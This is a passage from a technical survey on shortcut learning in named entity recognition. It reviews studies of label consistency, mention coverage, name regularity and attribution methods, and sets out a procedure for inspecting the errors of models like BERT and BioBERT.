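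For each of the eight attributes, they sorted the test items into groups from low to high values and computed F1 within each group. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between group order and F1. It equals 1 if F1 rises at every step. With four groups, swapping two neighbouring scores lowers it to 0.8. The correlation reflects only the order of the scores, so they also report the standard deviation of F1 across groups to show how much the scores differ. The table gives the range over the eleven models other than BERT, after averaging each model's results over the six datasets.

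| Attribute | Rank correlation with F1 | Standard deviation of F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Label consistency of the name | 0.77 to 0.93 | 11.4 to 21.2 |
| Label consistency of the token | 0.56 to 0.85 | 8.2 to 16.3 |
| Frequency of the name in training | 0.88 to 0.98 | 13.1 to 21.3 |
| Frequency of the token in training | −0.02 to 0.57 | 4.9 to 9.9 |
| Length of the name | −0.92 to −0.67 | 5.8 to 9.0 |
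| Length of the sentence | −0.25 to 0.08 | 3.8 to 5.6 |

Consistency is a good predictor by both measures. Token frequency is a poor one, especially for models with pretrained word vectors. Seeing a word often in training therefore does not help much if its labels there disagree with those in the test set. Pretraining reduced the effect of consistency but did not remove it. The standard deviation across consistency groups was 21.2 points for a network that learned its word vectors from scratch, and 11.6 for one that combined Flair with pretrained word vectors.

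Fu and colleagues conclude that even BERT and Flair fail on names with low label consistency. Name consistency correlated with F1 at 0.80 and 0.87 for the two Flair models. BERT did worst on the groups with low consistency and low name frequency. The gap between its best and worst consistency groups was highly significant (*p* = 1.7 × 10⁻⁸), but comparing the best group with the worst is likely to give a significant result whatever the attribute, so which groups did worst is more informative than the *p*-value.

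Fu and colleagues put all test names with a consistency of zero in a separate group, which held a large share of the test names. Few names can have had only wrong labels in training, so most of this group must be names that never appeared there. The lowest-frequency group contains the same unseen names, which helps to explain why name frequency predicts F1 at least as well as consistency does. Some of the correlation between consistency and F1 therefore reflects whether names appeared in training, and has little to do with conflicting labels.

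The other, more basic complication is that a model that used context perfectly would produce the same correlation. In the earlier example, the best possible model for the training data always answers "person" for "a letter from Jordan", so it gets all the person uses right and all the place uses wrong. Label consistency is 90% for the person uses and 10% for the place uses, so accuracy rises from 0% to 100% with consistency even though the model uses all the available context. A correlation between consistency and F1 can show where errors will occur, but it cannot prove that a model ignores context. To prove that, researchers have to change either the name or the sentence while keeping the other fixed.

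Comparisons between datasets are even weaker evidence, because tweets, for example, differ from newswire in spelling, length and subject as well as in label counts. Average consistency was lowest in the tweets, weblogs and broadcast conversation, and so were the best F1 scores, at 48, 66 and 81. The best scores on the other three datasets were 88 or more.

### Ambiguous words and wrong labels

Annotation mistakes can also lower consistency. Younes proposes reading entropy and consistency together: if a token's training labels are mixed and also tend to disagree with its test label, the cause may be inconsistent annotation rather than real differences in context. This helps in choosing which words to inspect, but identifying the cause requires reading the sentences. If "Jordan" were a person in half its uses and a place in the other half, it would have an entropy of one bit and an average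 consistency of 50%. An unambiguous word that annotators had labelled at random with one of two labels would have the same values.

A simple rule can detect some mistakes, since an I that follows an O is an error whatever the word means. Younes found 126 names in ANERCorp that break this rule, 84 of them in the test portion, and none in CoNLL-2003. Scoring software either repairs such names or discards them, so the same predictions can receive different F1 scores.

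Al-Duwais and colleagues checked ANERCorp with software that flags suspicious labels, had an annotator go through the whole corpus again, and changed 9,605 labels, or 6.4%. The original annotators had sometimes labelled the West Bank as a location and sometimes as O, and they were just as inconsistent with currencies. In 79% of the changes, a word labelled O was relabelled as part of a name. A model trained on the original corpus would thus have learned from the counts that some names are usually labelled O.

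After the correction, the F1 of AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, rose from 0.83 to 0.89 overall and from 0.68 to 0.86 on miscellaneous names. Younes had found the lowest consistency in ANERCorp for words inside miscellaneous names, where on average 94% of training occurrences disagreed with the test label. The large gain on these same names suggests that annotation errors account for much of the inconsistency there. However, the names also contain many unseen words, and it is unclear from the thesis how those words are counted in the average.

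AraBERT's score may have risen for several reasons, because Al-Duwais and colleagues changed the training labels, the test labels and some of the annotation rules. In a second experiment, which isolates the effect of the test labels, they trained XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, on English data and tested it on Arabic. The corrections therefore affected only the labels used for scoring. The base version's F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.62. Many of its apparent errors had been mismatches with faulty or differently defined labels. When a model gives a word its usual label and this differs from the annotation, the annotation may be wrong, so counting every such case as a shortcut error will overstate the problem.

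Splitting words into pieces adds another kind of ambiguity. BERT's tokenizer splits many words, and Younes represents each word by its first piece. Different words often share a first piece, so the number of distinct units in CoNLL-2003's training set falls from 23,623 to 11,243. The label counts of those words are then combined, which raises entropy. The rise is larger in English than in Arabic, where the tokenizer used for AraBERT splits fewer words.

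### How much of the test set occurs in training

Mention coverage, the share of test mentions that also occur in the training data, shows how much a model could achieve by memory alone. *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reports that 58.4% of the 2,314 test mentions in ACE2005, a widely used English dataset, also appear among its 18,739 training mentions. Coverage of proper names alone may be lower, because ACE2005 also marks pronouns and common nouns that refer to people, places and organisations, and a word like "he" is almost certain to recur.

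Biomedical datasets have no such pronouns, yet their coverage is higher. Kim and Kang divided the test mentions in three datasets into names that occur in the training data, new names for concepts that occur in it, and names for concepts that do not.

| Dataset | Test mentions | Name seen in training | New name, known concept | New concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | 787 | 65.4% | 24.3% | 10.3% |
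| BC5CDR, diseases | 4,244 | 62.3% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 5,347 | 64.3% | 8.5% | 27.2% |

High coverage inflates overall scores, since models find seen names more reliably than unseen ones, as Kim and Kang's recall figures confirm. If *c* is the coverage, then overall recall is

*R* = *c* × *R*seen + (1 − *c*) × *R*unseen.

Suppose a model finds 95% of the mentions that appeared in its training data and 75% of those that did not. If 65% of the mentions in a test set are seen ones, its recall is 88%. On new text where only 20% are seen, its recall would fall to 79%. Lin and colleagues argue that real applications resemble the second case, because most of the names in them are new, and that other methods are better suited to recognising known names.

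Coverage counts a mention as seen if the string occurred in training, even if that string usually had another label. It also doesn't measure changes in how common each type of name is. ANERCorp's test portion is the last sixth of the corpus. In Al-Duwais and colleagues' counts, words in people's names make up 3.9% of the training portion and 6.0% of the test portion, while the share for locations falls from 3.4% in training to 3.0% in test. Both portions come from the same newspapers and annotators, so label shares can change this much even within one corpus.

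### Information in names and in contexts

Label counts describe only the token, so we can't use them to judge whether the rest of the sentence would predict its label better. In *Towards Building More Robust NER Datasets*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one BERT model to predict a name's type from the name alone, and another to predict it from the sentence with the name masked out. They compared each with a model that received an empty input and could learn only how common each type is.

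The comparison uses a quantity called V-information. Ordinary mutual information measures how much *X* reveals about *Y* in principle, whereas V-information measures how much a particular family of models, V, can extract:

*I*(*X* → *Y*) = *H*(*Y* | ∅) − *H*(*Y* | *X*).

Here *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the best model in the family assigns to the correct type when its input is *X*. *H*(*Y* | ∅) is the same average for an empty input. In practice, a fine-tuned BERT stands in for the best model. The result is in bits and cannot exceed two when there are four types, as in CoNLL-2003.

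The same idea applies to a single example. If a model gives the correct type a probability of *p*(*y* | *x*) with the input and *p*(*y* | ∅) without it, the pointwise V-information is

PVI = log₂ [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | ∅)].

This has the same form as PMI, but uses a model's probabilities instead of counted shares, so it gives a value even for a name that never occurred in training. The context-entity information margin is the value for the name minus the value for the context. It is positive when the name is the easier clue and negative when the context is.

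Ma and colleagues give examples at both extremes. In a sentence that mentions a "Mr. Apple", the context provides 1.63 bits in favour of "person", no doubt because of the "Mr.", and the name provides −6.62 bits, so the margin is −8.25. The model that received only "Apple" gave "person" about a hundredth of the probability that it has without any input. In a quoted complaint that America "is playing a trick on us", the name provides 1.78 bits and the context −5.25, because the context suggests a person, so the margin is 7.03.

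In all six datasets that Ma and colleagues examined, names carried more V-information than contexts, and in most of them more than one bit. The next table is based on their counts of individual examples, in which they treat name and context as equally easy when the margin is between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Dataset | Context easier | About equal | Name easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (news) | 8% | 78% | 14% |
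| OntoNotes 5.0 (mixed sources) | 8% | 68% | 24% |
| ACE2005 (mixed sources) | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Bio-NER (biology) | 4% | 72% | 24% |
| Twitter (social media) | 15% | 51% | 34% |
| WNUT-2017 (social media) | 26% | 45% | 29% |

Useful context is thus common in these datasets, but it mostly accompanies names that are just as informative. Gradient starvation would lead us to expect models to neglect the context in such cases. Only the examples in the first column require a model to use more than the name, and they are the smallest group in every dataset.

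The measurements don't cover the part of NER that finds where names start and end, so they exclude errors like the one with "encephalopathy". Both models were given the words that formed the name and only had to choose its type. The measurements also show what a model can extract from each source separately, which may differ from what a labeller uses when it has both.

### Adding examples with easier contexts

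To test whether the margin affects what a labeller learns, Ma and colleagues trained BERT on 1,000 randomly chosen examples from CoNLL-2003, then on the same examples plus 1,000 from one of the three groups. They repeated this on ACE2005. They evaluated the models on the ordinary test set and on two modified versions of it from TextFlint, a toolkit for testing language software.

The OOV (out-of-vocabulary) test set replaces names with unseen names of the same type. In one sentence, "Bazemore" replaces a person's name and "Commodore Books" replaces an organisation's. The CrossCategory set replaces names with names of a different type but keeps the original labels. In one sentence, a player called "The Yellow" misses two of his club's games, and the correct label is still "person". Each set contains about 3,500 sentences for CoNLL-2003 and 1,300 for ACE2005. The table shows F1 scores.

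| Training examples | CoNLL-2003 ordinary | CoNLL-2003 OOV | CoNLL-2003 CrossCategory | ACE2005 ordinary | ACE2005 OOV | ACE2005 CrossCategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random | 87.15 | 64.28 | 40.74 | 81.44 | 73.91 | 39.04 |
| + 1,000 with easier names | 87.61 | 63.77 | 40.91 | 83.56 | 73.64 | 40.80 |
| + 1,000 about equal | 87.51 | 64.05 | 41.55 | 84.74 | 74.54 | 41.99 |
| + 1,000 with easier contexts | 87.50 | 67.96 | 44.93 | 83.36 | 76.56 | 42.86 |

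On CoNLL-2003, adding examples with easy contexts and hard names raised F1 by 3.68 points on unseen names and by 4.19 points on names with switched types. The other two additions changed these scores by less than a point and slightly lowered the score on unseen names. All three additions improved the score on the ordinary test set by about the same amount, so that test did not reveal the difference. Examples where name and context were equally informative barely improved robustness, which supports the view that a model learns little from context that isn't needed to label the name.

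The results on ACE2005 are less clear. The examples with easier contexts again helped most on both modified sets, but on names with switched types they added 3.82 points, compared with 2.95 for the equally informative examples. Some of the improvement there probably came from having more training data of any kind.

For CoNLL-2003, the type of training example mattered more than the number. The same encoder trained on the full training set of about 15,000 sentences scored 44.48 on names with switched types, no better than when trained on the 2,000 examples that included the easy contexts. It did better on unseen names, at 70.89. Ma and colleagues then rebuilt whole training sets on this principle. They used only encoders with fewer than a billion parameters and left open whether large language models behave the same way.

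The low scores on the CrossCategory sets make the models look worse at using context than they are, because some sentences don't contain enough information to determine the correct label. In one ACE2005 sentence, Solomon has been associated with "Clive" since 1987. "Clive" is labelled "organisation", but a careful human reader would answer "person". Nobody knows what score a perfect reader would get, so differences between models on these sets are more informative than the scores.

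The gains could also come from the names in the training examples rather than from greater use of context. Examples with easier contexts differ from the rest in that their names tend to be rare, complicated or ambiguous. A model trained on them sees a wider variety of names, which could help it with unseen names even if it relied no more on the sentence. This explains less well the gain on names with switched types, which was at least as large in both datasets, because familiarity with those names favours the wrong type.

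## Inspecting the errors models make

We can use label counts to find risky words, but the counts are the same for every model trained on a dataset, so we have to read a particular model's errors to find out whether it follows them. Kim and Kang did this for disease names in a study published as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. They first separated the names a model could have memorised from those it could not.

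### Recall on seen and unseen names

Kim and Kang divided test mentions into three groups: names a model could memorise from the training data, new synonyms for known concepts, and new concepts. They matched names by their strings, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and matched concepts by their identifiers in medical databases. Synonyms such as "Motrin" and "ibuprofen" share an identifier.

The table shows the recall of several encoders and two dictionaries on the diseases in BC5CDR. The first dictionary holds only the names annotated in the training data and marks each one wherever it occurs in the test text, with the longest match taking priority. The second adds synonyms from medical databases.

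| Method | Memorisable | New synonym | New concept | All mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 93.3% | 74.9% | 73.7% | 86.3% |
| BERT | 91.5% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 81.4% |
| Dictionary of training names | 96.7% | 0% | 0% | 61.4% |
| Dictionary with synonyms | 96.0% | 32.9% | 0% | 67.8% |

The dictionary of training names works like the majority-label tagger, but on whole names instead of words. Its recall is higher than BioBERT's on memorisable names and 71% of BioBERT's overall, although it uses no context from the sentence. It produces more false names, with a precision of 75.9% compared with BioBERT's 82.4%. Kim and Kang report only recall for the three groups because a false name belongs to none of them.

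BioBERT's recall is 18 to 20 points lower on unseen names than on memorisable ones, possibly because the words in an unseen name are rare, the name has an unusual form, or its words had other labels in training. Extra pretraining on biomedical articles gave BioBERT an advantage over BERT of less than 2 points on memorisable names but more than 10 on each unseen group. Some of BERT's failures on unseen names therefore came from unfamiliarity with biomedical language, which label counts do not measure.

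### Three errors and their label counts

Kim and Kang sampled 100 of BioBERT's errors on unseen disease mentions in BC5CDR and attributed 36 of them to statistical cues in the training data, namely the label each word usually had there. BioBERT's recall implies that it missed about 410 unseen mentions. If the sample is representative, around 150 of those errors belong in this category, or 3.5% of all disease mentions in the test set.

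With a sample of 100, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 46%. The classification adds more uncertainty, because the paper gives no rule for deciding that an error came from label counts and no measure of agreement between readers. It also doesn't break down the other 64 errors. However, it prints three of the errors with some of the relevant label counts, so we can check whether the counts predict what the model did.

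The first is the familiar "acute encephalopathy", where BioBERT did exactly what the count for "encephalopathy" predicts.

The second example comes from a sentence about patients with "anterior infarction (ANT-MI)" and "inferior infarction (INF-MI)". BioBERT found both full names but missed the abbreviations. In training, "MI" was always labelled B, but here its label is I because the name starts at "ANT" or "INF". A model that follows the training counts would mark "MI" alone as a name. If a model instead labels the whole abbreviation O, the count for "MI" can't explain the error, and the unusual form of "ANT-MI" is a more likely cause.

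The third is "epithelial defects", where the usual labels are O for "epithelial" and I for "defects", an invalid sequence. BioBERT labels each token separately, so it could have produced this sequence or labelled both words O. If it produced the sequence and the scoring software discarded it, both words fit the explanation. If it labelled both words O, it did not give "defects" its usual label, perhaps because of the word before it, and the error comes partly from using context badly.

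The first example fits the explanation well, but the other two fit it only if the model gave each token the label that the counts predict. Kim and Kang also retrained BioBERT with a method that reduces the influence of label counts, and the retrained model corrected the first and third errors but not the second.

A match between a wrong prediction and the majority label is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a corpus has three labels, B, I and O, and a token's correct label is I but its majority label is B. A wrong prediction must be B or O, so a model making random errors would match the majority label half the time. To show that label counts cause errors, we need more matches than this, or a comparison with similar tokens that have a different majority label.

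### A new name with an unfamiliar form

Kim and Kang also tested a name that could not have been in the training data. They collected 5,000 sentences containing "COVID-19" from biomedical abstracts published up to March 2021 and counted a mention as found if the predicted name contained the whole string. BioBERT found 45.7% of the mentions when trained on NCBI-disease and 3.4% when trained on BC5CDR, compared with 90.5% and 86.3%, respectively, of all mentions in those datasets' own test sets.

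Many of the sentences made clear that COVID-19 was a disease, as in "treatment of COVID-19 patients with hypoxia". More training data did not solve the problem either. BioBERT found only 12.7% of the mentions after training on MedMentions, a corpus with several times as many disease names. Kim and Kang suspected that the form of the name was the cause, so they edited the test sentences and then the training data. The table shows the resulting recall.

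| Change | Trained on NCBI-disease | Trained on BC5CDR diseases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 3.4% |
| "COVID-19" becomes "COVID" in the test | 85.8% | 55.1% |
| One training abbreviation becomes a name like "IST-5" | 51.0% | 14.8% |
| Ten training abbreviations become such names | 56.6% | 27.6% |
| "EA-2" becomes "EA" in training | 11.2% | name not present |

Shortening "COVID-19" to "COVID", with the rest of each sentence unchanged, raised recall by 40 and 52 points. The label count of "COVID" cannot explain this, because both corpora are older than the disease and the word has no count in either. But the edit also removed the hyphen and "19", which are separate tokens with their own label counts. It made the test more lenient too, since a model that marked "COVID" but left out "-19" would fail on the original sentences and pass on the edited ones.

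The changes to the training data avoid both problems because they leave the test sentences unchanged. The invented names consist of three to five random capital letters, a hyphen and one to three digits. Adding ten of them leaves "COVID" without a count and barely changes the counts for "19" or for the hyphen, which is common in biomedical text, yet recall rose by 11 and 24 points. Removing the hyphen and digit from one disease name, "EA-2", cut recall from 45.7% to 11.2%. BioBERT must have learned something about the pattern of letters, hyphen and number that counts for individual tokens don't capture.

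Researchers use the term "name regularity" for the degree to which names of one type share such patterns. It can mislead a model much as a word's usual label can. BC5CDR contains many chemicals with names like "MK-486" and "FLA-63", which are labelled O when the task is to find diseases. Training on them encourages a model to treat the pattern as a sign that a name is not a disease. The remedy may differ, however, because correcting the label counts of individual words would not necessarily change what the model has learned about the pattern. Encoders pretrained since 2020 have been trained on many mentions of "COVID-19", so testing them in the same way would require a more recent name.

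### A procedure for inspecting errors

The following steps extend Kim and Kang's approach and can be used with any sequence labeller whose training data is available.

1. Draw a random sample of errors from the development data, the labelled text set aside for tuning. Studying errors in the test set makes it less useful for measuring later improvements, as Bernier-Colborne and Langlais point out in *HardEval* (2020). Sort the errors into missed names, false names, wrong boundaries and wrong types. The Python library nervaluate, which *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs* (2023) used to compare errors on original and altered text, produces similar categories automatically.

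2. Look up the training labels of every token in the name and of the tokens on either side. Keep B and I separate, and record the number of occurrences as well as the shares, since a share of 100% means little for a word that occurs once. A token that never occurred has no majority label, so its error needs another explanation, such as an unfamiliar form.

3. Compare the label that the model gave each token with the majority label. The error is a candidate for the shortcut only if the two agree and the correct label differs. Use the model's output before any scoring software has repaired it. Models that label each token independently often produce invalid sequences, as Younes notes, and repairs can hide them.

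4. Check for annotation errors by reading the training sentences as well as the test sentence. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais found that "EASTERN" occurs 16 times in the CoNLL-2003 training data, always in the heading "EASTERN DIVISION" and always as part of a name. In the test data, "EASTERN CONFERENCE" occurs four times and is labelled O each time. A model that marks it as a name agrees with the training labels, and may well be right. Ideally, a second person should classify the same errors without seeing the first person's decisions.

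5. Change one thing and run the model again. For "epithelial defects", first replace "epithelial" with several adjectives that are common in disease names. If the model now finds the disease, its error depended on "epithelial". Then restore the word and rewrite the sentence so that a disease is clearly meant. If the model still finds none, it is giving the context too little weight. Make the same edits to some sentences that the model labelled correctly, to see how often they change a prediction anyway.

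The fifth step can show that a prediction depends on a word, but not that it depends on the word's label count. The model may instead be relying on the spelling of "epithelial", its meaning, or what the encoder learned about it during pretraining. Separating these explanations requires changing the word's labels in the training data and retraining, much as Kim and Kang did with "EA-2". This is practical for a small corpus and a model the size of BERT. Because fine-tuning results vary from run to run, the retraining should be repeated with several random seeds.

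### Finding the risky tokens automatically

HardEval automates the lookup in the second step. It finds the test tokens that never occur in the training data and those whose correct label differs from their majority label, then reports the share of each group that a model labels wrongly. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais applied it to four NER systems, of which BERT was the most accurate. The next table gives BERT's results, with the error rates in the last row calculated from the other figures.

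| Test tokens | CoNLL-2003: share of tokens | CoNLL-2003: error rate | CoNLL-2003: share of errors | OntoNotes: share of tokens | OntoNotes: error rate | OntoNotes: share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the training data | 12.2% | 6% | 40.0% | 2.3% | 8% | 9.2% |
| Correct label is not the majority label | 2.4% | 27% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 22% | 55.5% |
| All others | 85.4% | about 0.6% | 25.8% | 92.8% | about 0.7% | 35.3% |

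Tokens with an unusual label make up less than 5% of each test set but account for a third of BERT's errors on CoNLL-2003 and more than half on OntoNotes. Still, BERT labelled 73% and 78% of these tokens correctly, respectively, whereas a majority-label tagger would get them all wrong. Even in 2020, then, BERT was doing much more than recalling labels. Like low label consistency, the high error rate on these tokens doesn't prove that BERT neglected context.

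To test the effect of a change in text source, Bernier-Colborne and Langlais also trained the systems on five of the six kinds of text in OntoNotes, such as broadcast news and telephone conversations, and tested them on the sixth. Averaged over the six choices, BERT's error rate on tokens with an unusual label rose to 32%, from 22% when it trained on all six. Its error rate on unseen tokens rose only from 8% to 9%, though on unseen tokens inside names it rose from 13% to 20%. The smaller training sets may explain part of the increase.

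The word "Santa" is an example of such a shift within a single dataset. It appears three times in the CoNLL-2003 training data, twice in place names and once in a person's name. Most of its uses in the test data refer to a company, Santa Fe Pacific Gold, so their correct label is one that "Santa" never had in training.

HardEval can miss errors like the one with "encephalopathy" because it merges B and I. It also counts every wrong label in a group, whether or not the model chose the majority label, so the third step of the procedure is still necessary. HardEval works for any sequence labelling task, and its code is public.

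*TMR* (Tough Mentions Recall; Tu and Lignos, 2021) does something similar for whole names. It calculates recall separately for three groups of mentions. The first contains names that were annotated in training, but only with a different type, such as "Newcastle" when it is a location in training and a football club in the test data. The second contains names that were never annotated in training. The third contains names that have more than one type in the test data, such as "Boston" for both the city and its baseball team.

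On a corrected version of CoNLL-2003, Flair had a higher overall recall than BERT, 93.7% compared with 92.4%. But on names with a type they did not have in training, BERT's recall was higher, 85.3% compared with 78.5%. Tu and Lignos conclude that BERT is better at labelling such names. This group has only 85 mentions, so the difference amounts to about six names, and they acknowledge that its reliability is hard to assess. BERT's recall on such names was 34 points lower in Spanish than in English, a weakness that was not visible in its overall score.

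TMR covers only strings that annotators marked as names. If a phrase was always labelled O in training and is a name in the test, TMR counts it as unseen. It therefore cannot distinguish a case like "epithelial defects", where a word's usual label is wrong, from a name made of unknown words. HardEval can distinguish them, so the two tools are complementary.

Another way to find difficult examples is to use the model's confidence. *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (2026) defines its hard test set as the tweets in which a fine-tuned model gives at least one predicted label a probability below 90%. This helps decide which texts to pass to a larger model, but it is a poor way to look for the shortcut, because a word that always had the same label in training is likely to produce a confident prediction even when the prediction is wrong.

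### Tracing a prediction back to a word

Attribution methods give each input word a score for its influence on a prediction. In principle, they could show without editing the sentence whether a labeller relied on the word itself or on its neighbours. Researchers have tested the methods below only on models that assign one label to a whole text or pair of texts.

Du and colleagues compared attribution scores with label statistics for natural language inference and for fact checking. They ranked words by local mutual information,

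LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) log [*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*)],

which is pointwise mutual information weighted by how often the word and label occur together. A word that occurs once therefore ranks low, however skewed its label. To score influence, they used integrated gradients. This method moves the input in small steps from a blank baseline to the actual text, averages the gradient of the prediction along the way, and multiplies it by the distance moved.

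As reported earlier, the most influential word was among the top 5% of the ranking in a quarter of the inference examples, but in only 11% of the fact-checking examples. A high influence score for "not" also doesn't mean that the model relied on "not" alone, because Du and colleagues calculated the scores for the classifier on top of BERT. Its inputs are BERT's output vectors, each of which already contains information from the surrounding words.

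Attribution methods also disagree with one another, and for real data we seldom know which is right. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by planting shortcuts, artificial tokens that determined the label, in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, the label depended on a single token, and in the others it depended on two tokens occurring together or on their order. Models trained on this data scored almost 100% on new examples containing the shortcut, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the first group must have been using the planted tokens.

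For BERT, the length of each token's gradient vector was the best method and one of the simplest. It ranked the planted tokens highest with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests, and 0.87 in the worst. Integrated gradients did much worse, with precision between 0.47 and 0.99 in its best configuration and as low as 0.10 in others. For the LSTM, an older type of network, gradient length found only about half of the planted tokens when the shortcut involved two tokens. A method that works for one model may therefore fail for another, and the only way to know is to plant a shortcut and test whether the method finds it.

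Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, looked for the parts of a network responsible for the shortcut. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, but accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the name from the negative reviews replaced the original actor's name. The effect was weaker when the actor also appeared in some reviews with the other label.

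They then used path patching, which replaces one component's output with its output for a similar text, here one with a neutral name in place of the actor's, and records how the prediction changes. The most important components were a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. These heads responded to the actor's name and pushed the prediction towards a label regardless of the rest of the review. Restoring the activity along this path in reviews with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the actor's effect in positive reviews and 69% in negative ones. Disabling the heads reduced the effect with little harm to other predictions.

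This result may not carry over to sequence labelling. A review classifier predicts at the end of the text, so it needs attention heads to bring the name there. A sequence labeller predicts at the word itself, where the word's identity is already available, so it needs heads mainly to bring in context. The search would therefore have to look for heads that contribute too little. Attribution scores are also hard to interpret here, because a word should influence its own label and no known threshold separates proper influence from too much.

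### From association to use

UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) is the tool closest to the full inspection procedure. It finds shortcuts in text classifiers and checks whether a model uses them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the training data. It then removes a pattern from texts without changing their correct label and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

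On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including negation in the hypothesis and word overlap between the two sentences. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had about ten times the usual odds of occurring with its label, yet neither model depended on it. A strong association in the training data therefore does not prove that a model has learned a shortcut, which is a reason for caution when diagnosing errors from label counts alone.

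Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the edited texts by hand and found that 94 kept their correct label. They acknowledge that an edit can change other properties of a text. They also acknowledge that UNMASK often removes several patterns together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. Like the attribution methods, UNMASK has been tested only on whole texts and pairs of texts.

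One step of UNMASK would be useful for sequence labelling. Before making any edits, it takes examples where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, and checks whether the model predicts that label more often than when the pattern is absent. For a labeller, we could take all test tokens whose correct label is I and compare how often the model outputs B for those whose majority label is B and for those with a different one. This comparison would supply the baseline that Kim and Kang's sample lacks.

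The edits need more adaptation. In film reviews, UNMASK found many words that were strongly associated with a positive or negative label, but removing them while preserving the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words express the sentiment that the classifier is meant to detect. Similarly, "encephalopathy" names a disease, so replacing it with another disease word would probably leave the prediction unchanged and tell us little about the shortcut. It would be more informative to keep the word but change its role, for example by adding "acute" before it, and then check whether the model changes its label from B to I.

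## Experiments that replace names or remove context

Editing one sentence can show that a prediction depends on a particular word. To find out how much a labeller depends on names in general, researchers replace or hide the names throughout a dataset and leave the surrounding words unchanged. Lin and colleagues replaced the names in ACE2005 and retrained their model on each altered version, so their results show what a model learns when one kind of information is missing. The model was BERT with a conditional random field, a final layer that picks the most probable label sequence for the whole sentence.

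The experiments altered the data in four ways. Name permutation replaces each distinct name with a random string of words, using the same string wherever that name occurs. Mention permutation draws a new string for every occurrence. Context reduction keeps only some of the training sentences and fills copies of them with other names of the same type, so that no name is lost. Mention reduction keeps every sentence but only some of the names.

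| Version | Training sentence | Training sentence | Test sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Putin concluded his two days of talks | Blair spoke to Bush on April 5 | Putin will face re-election in March 2004 |
| Name permutation | the united concluded his two days of talks | Hillsborough spoke to analysts on April 5 | the united will face re-election in March 2004 |
| Mention permutation | the united concluded his two days of talks | Hillsborough spoke to analysts on April 5 | which girl will face re-election in March 2004 |
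| Context reduction | original, plus copies with Blair and Bush | absent | original |
| Mention reduction | Blair concluded his two days of talks | Blair spoke to Blair on April 5 | original |

After name permutation, a model can still memorise that "the united" is a person, but the form of the string no longer indicates its type. After mention permutation, memorising strings doesn't help either, so the model has only the context to use. Lin and colleagues chose ACE2005 because it marks pronouns and common nouns as well as proper names. In a dataset that marks only proper names, the context alone would not show whether the missing word was "Putin", which the model should mark, or "he", which it should not.

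The next table gives F1 for five of the seven types and for all types together.

| Type | Original | Name permutation | Mention permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 86.31 | 73.41 | 61.78 |
| Organisation | 76.49 | 44.34 | 39.40 |
| Country, city or other political unit | 80.89 | 49.71 | 33.27 |
| Facility | 69.23 | 37.96 | 32.16 |
| Weapon | 74.70 | 33.33 | 9.38 |
| All types | 81.76 | 62.28 | 51.58 |

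Lin and colleagues attribute the first drop, of 19.5 points, to the loss of name regularity. But replacing "Putin" with "the united" also removes whatever BERT learned about Putin in pretraining and inserts a phrase with a misleading meaning, so the drop combines all three effects.

BERT's score of 51.58 shows that it can learn a good deal from context alone, at least when the entities are people. Some of the score may be an artefact, though. "Which girl will face re-election" is odd English, so a model could find many of the mentions just by detecting words that don't fit.

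### Do repeated names weaken the learning of context?

Lin and colleagues also scored seen and unseen mentions separately. In the permuted data, a mention counts as seen if its replacement string appeared as a mention in the training data.

| Version | Precision, seen | Recall, seen | Precision, unseen | Recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.37% | 89.08% | 72.97% | 79.11% |
| Name permutation | 82.47% | 76.31% | 38.29% | 46.72% |
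| Mention permutation | none seen | none seen | 49.40% | 54.01% |

With name permutation, the model still found 76% of the seen mentions even though their names were now arbitrary strings, so it had evidently memorised them. On unseen mentions, its recall was 46.72%, compared with 54.01% for the model trained with mention permutation. Neither model could use the form of an unseen name, so both had to rely on context, and the model whose training names never repeated did this better.

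Lin and colleagues conclude that high mention coverage makes models learn less about context. If a model can label frequent names from memory, training does less to teach it the patterns around them. Gradient starvation would produce the same effect.

However, the two recall figures cover different sets of mentions. After mention permutation, every test name is new, so the 54.01% covers practically the whole test set. (The precision and recall in the last row give an F1 of 51.6, the score for all mentions.) The 46.72% covers only the mentions whose original names were absent from training, about 42% of the total. The other 58% include most of the pronouns, whose contexts may be easier. If the model trained with mention permutation also had a recall of 46.72% on the harder 42%, it would need 59.2% on the rest to reach 54.01% overall. A difference of 12.5 points between the two groups is quite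 possible, and in that case repetition would not have affected how well the model learned context.

A larger share of people in the test group can't account for the whole gain, because recall on unseen mentions was higher with mention permutation in each of the four main types, by 4 points for people and for political units, 7 for facilities and 11 for organisations. Lin and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they divided the data differently, although they don't report how much results varied between training runs.

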